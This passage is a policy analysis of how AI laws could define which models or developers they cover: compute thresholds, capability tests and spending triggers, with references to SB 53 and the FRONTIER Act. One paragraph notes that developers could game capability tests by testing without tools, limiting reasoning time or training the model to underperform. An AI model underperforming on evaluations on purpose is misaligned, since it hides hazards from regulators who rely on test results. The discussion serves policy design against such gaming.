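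Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would need no official decisions. They estimated in 2025 that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The median would be 6 to 8 with a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 with a factor of about 32. A regulator could give developers some certainty by fixing the comparison at the start of each quarter, although companies often plan large runs more than three months ahead.

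One company's decision could still exempt another's model. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and the law covers a new model trained with 2 × 10^26. If a competitor then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. The next model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, though it could do just as much harm. A large company could game the rule by accepting duties for one enormous model to exempt its smaller ones. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

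Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed threshold and one that follows the frontier depends partly on the source of the risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after larger models appear, which favors a fixed threshold. A threshold that follows the frontier makes more sense if the main problem is that nobody yet understands the newest models.

A rule that covers any model meeting either threshold would soon add little to the fixed threshold alone. Once the largest run passes 10^27 FLOP, every model within a factor of ten of it is above the fixed threshold of 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026.

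Compute thresholds also count reasoning training and the computation used to run a model badly or not at all, and changing the number does not fix this. The California report therefore recommends that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as the number. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the official could raise the figures for compute, revenue and spending but could not add a capability test.

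### Capability as the trigger

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do. For example, a law might cover any model that finds a certain share of the flaws in a set of test programs, or that gives a novice more than a certain amount of help with a dangerous experiment. The broader definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* is based on how far a model is behind the best, so it moves with the frontier. Unlike Kumar and Manning's threshold, it isn't affected by efficient training.

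The California report considers thresholds based on risk evaluations promising for safety policy because they match the policy's purpose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats capability as more closely tied to risk than compute is, and notes that OpenAI's own safety thresholds referred to capabilities. But it sees the two measures as serving different functions and doesn't propose replacing compute thresholds with capability thresholds. The FRONTIER Act similarly uses compute to determine which developers it covers, then requires the large ones to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks.

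The main difficulty is that developers run most of the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous properties triggered regulation, companies would have a reason not to look for or disclose them. A company could also test its model without useful tools, allow it little time to reason, or train it to do badly on the test. Each of these could lower the score and leave the hazard about the same.

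The California report compares capability thresholds to the US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy regardless of how the toy is used, but a model's score depends on the tools and computing time the tester provides, and experts still disagree about which tests are trustworthy. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

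These problems are much smaller if compute determines who must test and the results determine what happens next. A developer above the compute threshold could not avoid regulation by refusing to test, because the test would be compulsory. It could still test badly, so outside testers would need access to the model. Heim and Koessler recommended a similar arrangement in 2024, with compute as a first filter that regulators update and supplement with other measures.

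### The developer as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't insist on that figure or on research spending as the measure. A law could instead use spending on compute, or cover companies that meet any or all of several measures.

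They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their technology. In an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball argues that many model-based thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, and that the idea of a single finished model may become outdated if models keep learning after release.

Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal the plans for a better training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems. A company might own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent and another that can explain how to make a biological weapon, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A law that applies to the company also doesn't need a rule for when an updated model counts as new.

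The developer in the earlier example had no revenue and spent $8 billion on AI over three years. If it spent about the same amount each year, it would easily meet the $1 billion test, but SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act both put it in their lowest tier.

A company might try to game a spending test by dividing its research between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. So few companies are at the frontier that any attempt to do this would be obvious. Moving costs into categories that don't count as AI research would be harder to spot, and a legislature would need clear accounting rules to prevent it.

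The more serious problem is that a company could build a dangerous model while spending too little for the rule to cover it. The California report, published a few weeks earlier, advised against general measures of company size, such as employee count. It gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model, and noted that a size test could also catch large companies that are only trying out AI. A test based on AI spending avoids catching those large companies, but it can still miss a small company with an influential model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They have no good answer for regulating those developers, and recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

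The idea has influential supporters, some with an interest in the outcome. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors adopted part of the idea by making duties heavier for larger developers. Representative Scott Franklin argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As California puts SB 53 into practice, it still has to choose which companies should be subject to the rules, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

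Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise in which any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would take on duties for all its risky activities, including those involving smaller models. This would close a gap in SB 53, under which a company can train a large teacher model and release a capable student without publishing a report on the student. The compromise would not cover an unconnected company that distilled the same teacher for itself, so it would still need a capability trigger or a backstop duty.
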